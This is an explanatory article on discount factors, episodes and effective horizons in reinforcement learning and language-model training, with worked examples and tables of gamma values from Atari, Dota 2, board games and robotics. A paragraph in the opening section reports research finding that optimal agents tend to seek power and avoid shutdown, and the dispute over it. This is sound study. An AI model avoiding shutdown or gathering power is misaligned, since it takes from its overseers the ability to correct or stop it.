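# Discount factors and effective horizons in deep reinforcement learning and language-model training

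## Rewards, discounting and episodes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself to get higher scores more often. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play Go and StarCraft, control robots and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots. In most of these settings, the score arrives late. For example, a chess move that wins the game may not be rewarded until forty moves later.

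Training with rewards requires deciding how much late rewards count and when to stop counting them. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. An episode is one training attempt from start to end, after which the environment resets and no later reward counts towards that attempt. Together, γ and the episode largely determine how far ahead training pushes a system to look.

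### A robot with two shelves

For example, a warehouse robot starts at a loading dock with one parcel. It can drop the parcel on a near shelf for 2 points or carry it to a far shelf and drop it there for 10 points. Either drop ends the episode. The far trip uses battery charge, so the robot loses 1 point when it moves from the dock into the aisle and another when it moves from the aisle to the far shelf. From the aisle, it can also return to the dock, again losing 1 point.

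The robot is the agent, and the warehouse is its environment. The dock, the aisle and the far shelf are states, which describe the situation in which the agent has to choose. Its actions are the things it can do in a state (drop, move on, turn back). The points are rewards, and a cost is a negative reward. A policy is a rule that, in each state, picks an action or gives each action a probability.

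A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the reward rule, the discount factor and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. "Markov" means that what happens next can depend only on the current state and action. If a robot could run out of battery and get stuck in the aisle, "at the dock" would no longer be an adequate state, because the outcome of setting off would also depend on how far the robot had already driven that day. Adding the battery level to the state fixes this. Jaeger and Geiger (2023) write in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that designers usually either include the relevant past in the state or give the network a memory.

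A step in an MDP is one decision and has no fixed duration. The robot's steps might take half a minute each and a video-game player's a fraction of a second, so converting a per-step discount to clock time requires knowing how long a step lasts.

### Adding up the rewards

The return is the total that the agent tries to make large. Write r₀ for the reward that the present action earns, r₁ for the reward one step later, and so on. Then

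G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵏrₖ

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and onwards to the end of the episode, if there is one. The reward k steps ahead gets the weight γᵏ.

On the far trip, the robot receives rewards of −1, −1 and then 10. At γ = 0, only the first reward counts, so the return is −1. At γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. At γ = 1, the return is the undiscounted sum, 8. The near shelf gives its reward of 2 immediately, so its return is 2 for any γ.

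| γ | Weights on the three rewards | Return of the far trip | Return of the near drop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | −1 | 2 | near |
| 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 6.2 | 2 | far |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 8 | 2 | far |

The warehouse and the points are the same in all three rows, so the change in γ alone reverses the decision. The switch happens at γ = 0.6, where the far trip is worth exactly 2.

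Textbooks call an agent with γ = 0 myopic and say that it becomes more farsighted as γ approaches 1. Whether a particular γ is high enough depends on the environment. In this warehouse, 0.7 is high enough. If the far shelf were twenty moves away and its prize were 100, the far trip would still be worth 80 points undiscounted, but at γ = 0.7 its return would be about −3.3, well below the near shelf's. The term "farsighted" is therefore best kept for a discount factor close enough to 1 that the long-run result outweighs nearer rewards in the given environment.

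### Values and optimal policies

A value function gives the return that an agent can expect from each state, starting there and following a given policy. For the policy "always head for the far shelf" at γ = 0.9, we can work backwards from the far shelf, where the value is 10. The value is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 in the aisle and −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 at the dock, the same figure as before. Each value equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. This relation is called the Bellman equation. Many learning algorithms use it to improve the estimate for one state from the estimate for the next, without waiting for the episode to finish.

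Value is an expected return, so it averages over possible outcomes. If the far shelf is full half the time, and a drop there then earns nothing, the far trip from the dock has a value of −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 5 = 2.15. This is still slightly more than the 2 from staying near the dock, but on half of its far trips the robot ends up worse off than if it had stayed.

An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. In the original warehouse, the optimal policy at γ = 0.9 is to go to the far shelf and drop the parcel there. At γ = 0.5, the far trip is worth only 1 from the dock, so the optimal policy is to drop the parcel on the near shelf. A policy also specifies what to do in states the robot would never reach by following it. At γ = 0.5, the optimal action in the aisle is still to press on, because that is worth 4 from there and turning back is worth 0.

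A policy is optimal only relative to a reward rule and a discount factor. One can find an optimal policy by hand for a three-state warehouse, but for a game played from screen images, or for written language, a trained network only approximates one, sometimes badly.

### Tasks that end and tasks that do not

In another version of the task, the shift never ends, and after every drop a new parcel appears and the robot is back at the dock. A robot that always uses the near shelf earns 2 at every step, while one that always makes the far trip earns −1, −1, 10 repeatedly. With γ = 1, both totals grow without limit, so the return can no longer rank the two policies.

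Any γ below 1 keeps the total return finite, provided the rewards are bounded, because the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 that sum is 10, so the near policy is worth 2 × 10 = 20, while the far policy is worth about 22.9. The other standard approach is to drop discounting and compare average reward per step, which is 2 for the near shelf and 8/3, or about 2.67, for the far one. Temporary rewards don't affect an average over endless time, so a bonus of a thousand points on the first day would change neither average.

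A finite episode needs neither repair, because a sum with finitely many terms is finite even at γ = 1. But the episode has to end. In the original warehouse, a badly trained robot could shuttle between dock and aisle forever, losing a point at every step, and its undiscounted return would fall without limit. Designers usually prevent this by setting a maximum number of steps. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, make the same distinction and report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1, since every response has a finite length. Jaeger and Geiger treat ordinary image classification as an episode with a single step, in which the model labels one picture and receives one reward, so there are no later rewards to discount.

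The end of an episode can change behaviour as much as the discount factor can. At γ = 0.7, the one-parcel robot should make the far trip, which is worth 3.2 against 2 for the near one. On the endless shift, with the same γ and points, it should stay near the dock, because the near policy is worth about 6.7 and the far policy about 4.9. The robot could now spend the three steps it takes to fetch a distant parcel on near ones instead, so the far shelf becomes the better choice only once γ passes roughly 0.83. Readers therefore can't tell how farsighted a system is from γ alone; they also need to know the length and structure of the episode.

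### Language models as agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yang and colleagues describe this as an MDP in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is the model, which gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3). The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the only randomness comes from the model's sampling. An episode is one complete response. It ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit, so the policy largely determines the length of its episodes. Rewards are usually zero until the last token, when the whole response receives a single score. That score may depend on whether a mathematical answer is correct, or it may come from a reward model, a second network trained on people's preferences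 between responses. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), such episodes range from around 500 tokens for easy mathematics to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems.

When the model works with tools, an episode contains many exchanges with an outside environment. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as alternating model outputs and observations, each a sequence of tokens, with one reward when the run ends. One block of model output, usually ending in a tool call or an answer, is a turn. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example from a text adventure. The model writes "go south", and the game carries out the command only once it is complete, then replies that the player is in front of a garden. Training updates the model on the tokens of the command but not on those of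 the reply. The problem is now a partially observable MDP, because the game holds facts that the player has not yet seen. It is also less clear what counts as a step. Zhang treats tokens as actions for a single response and whole turns as actions for an agent run, and cites one software-engineering set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. With γ = 0.99, the final reward of such a run keeps a little over half its weight at the first turn if a step is a turn, but practically none if a step is a token.

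### The question about farsightedness

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, and that policies which maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown. The implications for human control are still disputed. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. The shutdown result describes optimal agents whose objective counts only long-run reward, whereas training produces approximate policies under particular discount factors, in episodes that end. This leaves open how farsighted trained game players, robots, chat models and language-model agents are.

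## What the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) measures

Researchers usually summarize a discount factor γ as a number of steps, 1/(1−γ), which they call the effective horizon. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. Despite the name, rewards still count however far past this horizon they fall, for any γ above 0.

### Two derivations

Take a reward of 1 at every step, forever. Its discounted total is

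S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

The discounted value of receiving one point at every step forever is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying by γ gives γS = γ + γ² + γ³ + …, so S − γS = 1 and S = 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this endless stream of points is worth as much as 100 points now. An agent that counted the next 100 rewards in full and ignored all later ones would put the same value on the stream.

The other derivation replaces discounting with a risk of ending. Suppose the warehouse robot doesn't discount, but has a 10% chance of breaking down for good after every step. On the far trip, it is certain to lose the first point, loses the second with probability 0.9 and collects the prize with probability 0.81. Its expected total is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2, the same as the discounted value of the trip at γ = 0.9. In general, an agent that survives each step with probability γ is still running k steps later with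 probability γᵏ, which equals the weight that discounting gives a reward k steps away. The expected number of steps on which it acts is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is again 1/(1−γ). Some papers leave out the first step. For a discount factor of 0.95, *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives a mean lifetime of 19 periods, where 1/(1−γ) gives 20.

Discounting is equivalent to a risk of termination only if that risk is the same whatever the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a constant γ may misdescribe cases where termination depends on states or actions. If robots break down mostly in the aisle, the model needs a separate survival probability for the aisle. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds such a probability for each state and action on top of the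 constant discount. An agent with γ = 0.99 chooses as if it faced a 1% risk of termination at every step, but none of its actions can lower that risk, so the discount itself gives it no reason to resist shutdown.

### How the weight is spread

The rewards from step k onwards have a combined weight of γᵏ/(1−γ), a share γᵏ of the total. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and the rewards from step 100 onwards carry 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%, of the weight. For any γ near 1, the share beyond the effective horizon is close to 1/e, about 37%.

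The half-life is the delay at which a reward's weight has fallen by half. It equals ln 2/ln(1/γ), or about 0.69 times the effective horizon when γ is near 1. At γ = 0.99 it is 69 steps, so the first 69 steps carry half of the total weight and the next 69 carry a quarter.

Authors use "effective horizon" for different quantities. Hutter's *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006) uses it for the half-life and calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon". An effective horizon of 69 steps in one paper and 100 in another can therefore both correspond to γ = 0.99.

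Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a definition that makes the cut-off explicit. Write Γₜ for the total weight of all rewards from step t onwards. The ε-effective horizon is then

Hₜ(ε) = min{k : Γₜ₊ₖ/Γₜ ≤ ε}

This horizon is the smallest number of steps that covers all but a fraction ε of the remaining weight. For a constant discount factor, it is log ε/log γ, rounded up to a whole step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, it is 299 steps, about three times 1/(1−γ). With ε = 0.5, it is 69 steps, which is Hutter's figure.

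Leike's definition also covers undiscounted episodes, where 1/(1−γ) is infinite and therefore uninformative. If an episode has n steps left and all of them count equally, the ε-effective horizon is n(1−ε), rounded up. With ε = 0.05, a 64-turn agent run trained at γ = 1 has a horizon of 61 turns at the start and 10 turns when 10 remain, because the end of the episode sets the horizon.

### Rewards beyond the horizon

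A large enough reward outweighs any discount. At γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.000043, so it has to be about 23,000 to match an immediate reward of 1. An optimal agent choosing between 1 point now and 30,000 points at that distance will therefore pursue the 30,000 points, even though they are ten effective horizons away.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight beyond it | Half-life (steps) | Steps holding 95% of the weight | Reward 1,000 steps away that matches 1 now |
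|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 7 | 29 | about 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 69 | 299 | about 23,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 693 | 2,995 | about 2.7 |

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes an agent at a fork that can go left for an immediate 10 points or right for 200 points that arrive four steps later. At γ = 0.5 the effective horizon is only two steps, but going right is still better because the delayed reward is worth 200 × 0.5⁴ = 12.5. Going left is better at γ = 0.4, where the delayed reward is worth 5.1.

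In another of their forks, the right branch gives a reward of 50 after one step and −50 a step later, while the left gives 10 immediately. The agent goes left at γ = 0.2, right at γ = 0.5 and left again at γ = 0.8, because a longer horizon also gives more weight to the later loss. Raising γ therefore doesn't steadily push an agent towards the option with the larger delayed reward.

The range of the rewards affects how strictly the effective horizon limits an agent's planning. Leike assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, the rewards from step 1,000 onwards can then add up to at most 0.0043, so they affect the agent's choice only when its options are otherwise nearly equal in value. Hutter also works with bounded rewards, and remarks that an agent with γ = 0.95 won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. This is a fair rule of thumb when the agent can earn some reward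 soon.

Rewards well beyond the effective horizon often still affect the optimal policy. Consider a game whose only reward is 1 point for a win on step 1,000. At γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100 steps, the win is worth 0.000043 from the opening position, but every alternative is worth 0, so the optimal policy still plays to win. A trained network may well fail to detect so small a difference. The discount here affects how the agent trades its chance of winning against speed, and it would accept half the chance of winning in order to win 69 steps sooner.

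The horizon also moves forward with the agent, so the agent can behave sensibly for much longer than its effective horizon. Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents to collect 40 rewards on a grid, with up to 5,000 steps to do it. Of the ten discount factors they tried, the best had an effective horizon of about 16 steps when the rewards lay in tight clusters and about 32 when they lay further apart. When the researchers instead put a single large reward at a distant goal, the best horizons ranged from 32 to 512 steps.

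### From steps to seconds

If each step lasts T seconds, the effective horizon in clock time is

H = T/(1−γ)

The same γ can thus mean very different things, as these illustrative step lengths show.

| One step is | Assumed duration | Effective horizon at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| a video frame | 1/60 of a second | 1.7 seconds |
| a token | 1/50 of a second | 2 seconds |
| a turn with a tool call | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
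| an hourly control decision | 1 hour | about 4 days |

Published horizons can follow different definitions, whether they are given in clock time or in steps. For OpenAI Five, its program for the video game Dota 2, OpenAI gives a half-life of 46 seconds at γ = 0.998, which corresponds to an effective horizon of about 66 seconds.

Seconds are a poor unit for a language model's horizon, because the same model on hardware twice as fast has half the horizon in seconds even though it makes the same choices. Tokens and turns are better units, and converting between them means changing γ. If one long step contains n short ones, a discount of γ per long step corresponds to γ^(1/n) per short step. The software-engineering runs that Zhang cites averaged about 2,050 tokens per turn, so a γ of 0.99 per turn would be about 0.999995 per token, with an effective horizon of roughly 204,000 tokens.

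Values this close to 1 can be correct. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process whose controller acts once an hour and which has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Reading γ as the probability of surviving each step gives γ ≈ 0.999998. The effective horizon is then about 56 years, which is longer than 20 years because most such processes would last beyond that.

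### An arbitrary time scale

The mathematics of discounting does not determine the right γ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, faced this problem when constructing AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent that was supposed to have no adjustable parameters. The horizon was the one significant arbitrary choice left. A fixed lifetime is arbitrary because designers seldom know it beforehand. Using a constant discount factor instead does not remove the choice, since "[e]very damping introduces a time scale," in this case 1/(1−γ).

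Hutter (2006) notes that every horizon is too short for some task. For example, a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess. In a finite MDP, optimal policies stop changing once γ is close enough to 1, but the threshold depends on the environment.

Hutter shows that the obvious remedy, letting the horizon grow without limit, can fail. In his example, an agent earns nothing while it works, but can take l days of paid holiday after √l days of work in a row. If it will run for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 and rest for 100. The longer it will run, the longer it should work first, so an agent with an infinite lifetime puts off the holiday forever and earns nothing. Hutter warns that letting γ approach 1 is prone to the same problem.

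Another option is to let the horizon grow with the agent's age. If the weight of the reward at step k falls as a power of k, such as 1/k², the horizon stays proportional to that age. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing, since people of age k seldom plan more than about k years ahead, but someone still has to choose the power. The 2003 paper leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a minor issue once the horizon is long enough, or a central problem for any planning system. It is at least a practical problem for trained systems, because an engineer has to set a value.

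### Other quantities called horizons

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use "effective horizon" to measure how hard an environment is to solve. Their measure is based on a simple algorithm that, at each step, tries every possible sequence of k actions m times, acting randomly after the sequence until the episode ends. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average score. With A actions available and episodes of T steps, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience, which equals T² × A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon is the smallest value of k + log_A m at which the algorithm finds an optimal policy at least half the time.

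Laidlaw and colleagues' measure can be small even when rewards come very late. Suppose each correct action earns a point, but the agent receives all the points at the end of a T-step episode. The agent has to take account of rewards T steps away, so it may perform badly with a short discount horizon. Their measure stays low because the agent can tell which first action is better by playing randomly to the end. If only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, their measure rises to roughly T. They set γ = 1, so 1/(1−γ) is infinite in all their environments. Across 155 of these environments, the bounds on training time given by their measure had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 with the actual training times of two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN respectively.

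How far ahead an agent searches when it plans is separate from its effective horizon. A chess program may search only ten moves ahead while pursuing a win without discounting later wins. A network trained at γ = 0.999 may react to each screen without searching ahead, because it learned the long-run consequences of its actions during training.

Cutting off the lookahead can also produce behaviour that discounting does not. Hutter describes an agent that can cash in only once, at a step of its choice, and gets (k−1)/k points if it does so at step k. If the agent counts only the present step and the next, then at every step it does better by planning to cash in at the next one, so it waits forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no cut-off, the agent plans from the start to cash in at step 4, and does so when it gets there.

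METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" that measures the difficulty of tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which an AI agent has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs the agent on the same ones and fits a curve of success against human time. For an agent built on GPT-5, the 50% point was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent's own running time is usually shorter, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update added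 much longer tasks.

METR's figure can't be converted into a discount factor. A model trained at γ = 1 may fail at ten-minute tasks, while a better model trained at the same γ may finish tasks that take people a day. The figure is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

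## Discount factors used for Atari, strategy games and robot control

Engineers who train agents for video games and robots have mostly chosen discount factors between 0.95 and 0.9999, which give effective horizons of 20 to 10,000 steps. For board games, where the only reward is the final result, they usually don't discount. Some of these horizons are short in clock time. An Atari agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of about seven seconds in a game that can run for half an hour.

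### Published values

Most of the systems in the table date from before 2025. DQN was the first program to reach human level on a large number of Atari games, and R2D2 and Agent57 later played the same games. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. MuZero learned those games and Atari without being given the rules, and AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn a model of their environment and use it to choose actions or to practise. PPO and SAC are general-purpose learning algorithms, and the table lists their default settings in Stable-Baselines3, a widely used open-source library. XQCfD, from 2026, trains simulated robot arms and hands, starting from demonstrations.

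| System | γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Effective horizon (time) | Episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015), Atari | 0.99 | 100 | 7 seconds | one game |
| R2D2 (2018) and MuZero (2019), Atari | 0.997 | 333 | 22 seconds | one game, up to 30 minutes |
| Agent57 (2020), Atari | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 100 to 10,000 | 7 seconds to 11 minutes | one game, up to 30 minutes |
| OpenAI Five (2018–19), Dota 2 | 0.998, later 0.99984 | 450, later 6,300 | 1 minute, later 14 minutes | about 45 minutes, 20,000 steps |
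| AlphaZero (2017) and MuZero, board games | 1 | no limit before the game ends | no fixed step length | about 80 moves in chess, 150 in Go |
| AlphaStar (2019), StarCraft II | 1 | no limit before the game ends | the whole game | one game |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | 0.997 | 333 | 22 seconds on Atari | depends on the task |
| TD-MPC2 (2023), robot control | 0.95 to 0.995 | 20 to 200 | depends on the robot | usually five effective horizons |
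| PPO and SAC, library defaults | 0.99 | 100 | depends on the task | depends on the task |
| XQCfD (2026), robot manipulation | 0.95 to 0.995 | 20 to 200 | depends on the robot | usually five effective horizons |

### Seven seconds of Atari

An Atari console shows 60 frames a second. Agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so they make 15 decisions a second. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) capped games at 30 minutes, or 27,000 decisions. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 decisions, or 6.7 seconds, so a 30-minute game is 270 effective horizons long. A reward one minute ahead has a weight of about 0.0001 at γ = 0.99, 0.07 at γ = 0.997 and 0.91 at γ = 0.9999.

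Agents with short horizons still do well on most Atari games. With an effective horizon of 22 seconds, R2D2 beat the human benchmark on 52 of the 57 standard games and MuZero on 51. Most of these games award points often, so an agent that pursues the next few points will usually play well overall.

Wang and Ueda (2021), in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, found that a larger γ didn't always improve play. They attribute this to the network having to predict distant rewards, which are often irrelevant to the task.

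Laidlaw and colleagues found something similar in their 155 environments, 67 of which came from Atari. In about two-thirds of the environments, an agent plays optimally if it always picks the action that would score best if every later action were random. This was true of 80 of the 95 environments that PPO solved within five million steps. However, their episodes had only 10 to 200 steps, so the result is weak evidence about games in which an early mistake loses points minutes later.

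### Why Skiing needs a long horizon

Skiing is one of the games that agents with ordinary discounts failed at. The player skis downhill through gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, the agent gets its reward only at the end, in proportion to the time taken. The score is the negative of the final time in hundredths of a second. The human benchmark is −4,337, or about 43 seconds. The best possible score is −3,272, and random play gets −17,098.

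One difficulty is that the penalty for a missed gate arrives only at the finish. If the agent misses a gate 30 seconds, or 450 decisions, before then, the five-second penalty has a weight at the time of the miss of only 0.01 at γ = 0.99, 0.26 at γ = 0.997 and 0.96 at γ = 0.9999.

A short horizon can also reverse the aim of the game. The only reward is a penalty at the finish, and a discounting agent can make that penalty count for less by finishing later. Of course, a later finish also makes the penalty itself larger. Measure the total penalty in steps and call it P. One step of delay raises it to P + 1 but multiplies its weight by γ, so delay pays whenever

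γ(P + 1) < P, which means P > γ/(1−γ)

The right-hand side is one step less than the effective horizon. So once the total penalty exceeds about one effective horizon, the agent gets a higher discounted return by skiing more slowly. The following comparison shows this for two clean runs, with returns calculated from the start of each run.

| γ | Discounted penalty, 40-second run | Discounted penalty, 60-second run | Run with the better return |
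|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 seconds | 0.007 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 0.997 | 6.6 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 0.9999 | 37.7 seconds | 54.8 seconds | 40 seconds |

At γ = 0.997, the effective horizon is about 22 seconds, which is shorter than even a perfect run, so an optimal agent would delay finishing for as long as the game allowed. A beginner needs a longer horizon than an expert. Random play takes 171 seconds including penalties, or about 2,565 steps, and from there a faster finish improves the discounted return only if γ exceeds roughly 0.9996.

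The published scores partly fit this account. MuZero scored −29,968, much worse than random play, as expected of an agent that had learned to delay. But a version of R2D2 with its usual discount averaged −10,784, better than random play, so trained networks don't always act fully on the incentive to delay.

With γ fixed at 0.9999, R2D2 did far better, playing at about human level. In the table by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, it averages −4,596, with a spread of 601, against the human −4,337, although they write that it surpassed the human benchmark. They also report that the same setting made training very unstable across the full set of games and lowered final performance.

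### How Agent57 chooses a discount

Agent57 gets around this problem by learning 32 policies at once, each with its own γ. One policy uses γ = 0.9999, six use values between 0.9999 and 0.997, one uses 0.997, and the other 24 use values from 0.997 down to 0.99. Most of the policies therefore have effective horizons of between 7 and 22 seconds, and only a few have horizons of minutes.

Agent57 also varies the bonus each policy gets for reaching unfamiliar situations. The bonus helps in games where an agent may need hundreds of actions to score its first points. It arrives much more often than points do, so Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave the most exploratory policies the shortest horizons. The policy with γ = 0.9999 gets no bonus.

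At the start of each game, a bandit algorithm picks one of the 32 policies. Bandit algorithms choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, favouring those that have done well while still trying the others. This one judges each policy by its total undiscounted score in recent games. The copies of the agent that gather training data pick a policy at random half of the time.

The bandit's choices varied by game and changed during training:

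- In Skiing, it moved to a high γ as soon as the agent began to learn.
- In Hero, it generally preferred a low γ and a strong novelty bonus throughout.
- In Gravitar, Crazy Climber, Beam Rider and Jamesbond, it began with exploratory policies and short horizons, then moved to longer ones as the agent improved.

Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games. It did so on 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues attribute the delay to the high discount factor, which makes returns vary more from game to game, so the agent needs more data.

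The Agent57 paper also tested the choice of γ separately from the novelty bonus, by giving R2D2 a bandit that chose among policies differing only in γ. This raised the number of games on which R2D2 beat the human benchmark from 52 to 54. On Skiing, the modified R2D2 scored −3,851, better than both the human benchmark and Agent57's −4,203.

In Agent57, the discount factor is a means to a high score. Each policy maximises a discounted sum of rewards, but the bandit picks whichever policy earns the most points over a whole game, even if that policy has a seven-second horizon and the alternative has an eleven-minute one.

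Wang and Ueda instead changed the learning algorithm. DQN learns partly from its own predictions, and this often becomes unstable as γ approaches 1. They modified the quantity that DQN minimises so that it could not diverge, then chose a γ between 0.99 and 0.9998 for each game, based on how often rewards appeared. The upper limit corresponds to an effective horizon of about five and a half minutes. They found that above 0.9999, random noise from training became about as large as the signal, and learning could stall.

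A large γ helped their agent most on Skiing, Private Eye and Venture. With the same discount factors, ordinary DQN was significantly unstable or diverged on every difficult game they plotted.

### OpenAI Five at one minute and at fourteen

A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps for OpenAI Five, which acted on every fourth frame (once every 0.133 seconds). The agent received rewards for winning and for smaller events such as kills and collecting resources, so the discount factor affected how much rewards from the next fight counted compared with those at the end of the game.

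The published horizons for OpenAI Five range from about one minute to 14 minutes because the team lengthened the horizon during training and also ran separate experiments. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives effective horizons in seconds.

| Stage | Effective horizon | γ | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, start | 60 seconds | 0.998 | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ |
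| Second run, start | 180 seconds | 0.9993 | about 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Second run, end | 360 seconds | 0.9996 | about 0.0006 |
| Main run, end | 840 seconds | 0.99984 | about 0.04 |

OpenAI gave a half-life of 46 seconds for γ = 0.998, the setting used early in the main run. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) gives the final setting as γ = 1 − 1/6300. This is an effective horizon of 6,300 steps, or 14 minutes at 0.133 seconds per step.

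To test whether longer horizons helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent they had trained at 180 seconds and continued training copies of it at several horizons, including 180 seconds for comparison. They then measured how often each copy beat the original. Longer horizons gave higher win rates, up to the longest tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains shrank as the horizon grew. The team started from a skilled agent because they didn't expect a beginner to plan that far ahead.

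Berner and colleagues found that a longer horizon improved play, and they conclude that their method could learn actions whose benefits come 6 to 12 minutes later. But the improvement may have another explanation. Raising γ also gives less relative weight to quick gains such as kills and more to destroying towers and winning. The agent might have won more often partly because its reward matched the real objective better, even if it hadn't learned to plan further ahead.

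The second run, which Berner and colleagues call Rerun, suggests that the last increase in horizon mattered little. They trained a new agent from scratch in the final version of the game environment and raised its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds. They had planned to raise it to 840 seconds, but stopped at 360 because the agent was already winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The two runs differed in other ways too, since the original agent had spent ten months adapting to changes in the game and its own network. Still, a six-minute horizon was clearly enough for play above the level that beat the world champions.

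To study how far ahead the trained agent planned, Raiman and colleagues trained small networks to predict events, such as the destruction of a tower, from the agent's internal state. They found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds before the agent carried them out. In one game against the world champions, their predictor indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them.

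This is much shorter than 14 minutes, but the two figures measure different things. The predictors discounted future events with an effective horizon of two minutes, so they were poorly suited to finding longer plans. A successful prediction also doesn't prove that the agent had a plan, because its internal state might have contained enough information about the game to predict where the next fight was likely. An agent can value distant rewards without planning that far ahead.

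### Undiscounted board games

AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and used no discount. It could do without one because every game ends. The return contains only that final reward, which is a moderate number of moves away, since Berner and colleagues give typical game lengths of 80 moves for chess and 150 for Go.

Without a discount, the expected return equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. This is what the designers want the agent to maximise, apart from how they value draws. A discount would sometimes make the agent accept a lower chance of winning in order to win sooner.

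Suppose a game has no draws, and a player can choose either a sharp attack, which ends the game in 20 moves and wins 70% of the time, or a patient plan, which takes 150 moves and wins 90% of the time.

| γ | Value of the attack | Value of the patient plan | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | patient plan |
| 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.18 | attack |

A discount would also make the agent try to drag out lost games. At γ = 0.99, a certain loss is worth −0.90 if it comes in 10 moves and −0.37 if it comes in 100. Without a discount, the agent has no preference between the two losses and no reason to finish a won game quickly, since a win on move 200 is worth as much as a win on move 40.

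AlphaStar applied the same undiscounted scheme to StarCraft II, where a game involves thousands of actions, so a long game doesn't force engineers to discount. Unlike AlphaZero's designers, however, AlphaStar's used records of human games to guide its training. OpenAI Five learned without human games, but it had frequent smaller rewards and a discount that gave a win 45 minutes away only 4% of its full weight.

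### Robot control and TD-MPC2's rule

In robot control, rewards often come at every step. For example, a simulated robot may be rewarded at each step for walking at the right speed. The discount factor γ is usually 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or five seconds if the robot makes 20 decisions a second. That is long enough for the return after a stumble to reflect the fall that follows.

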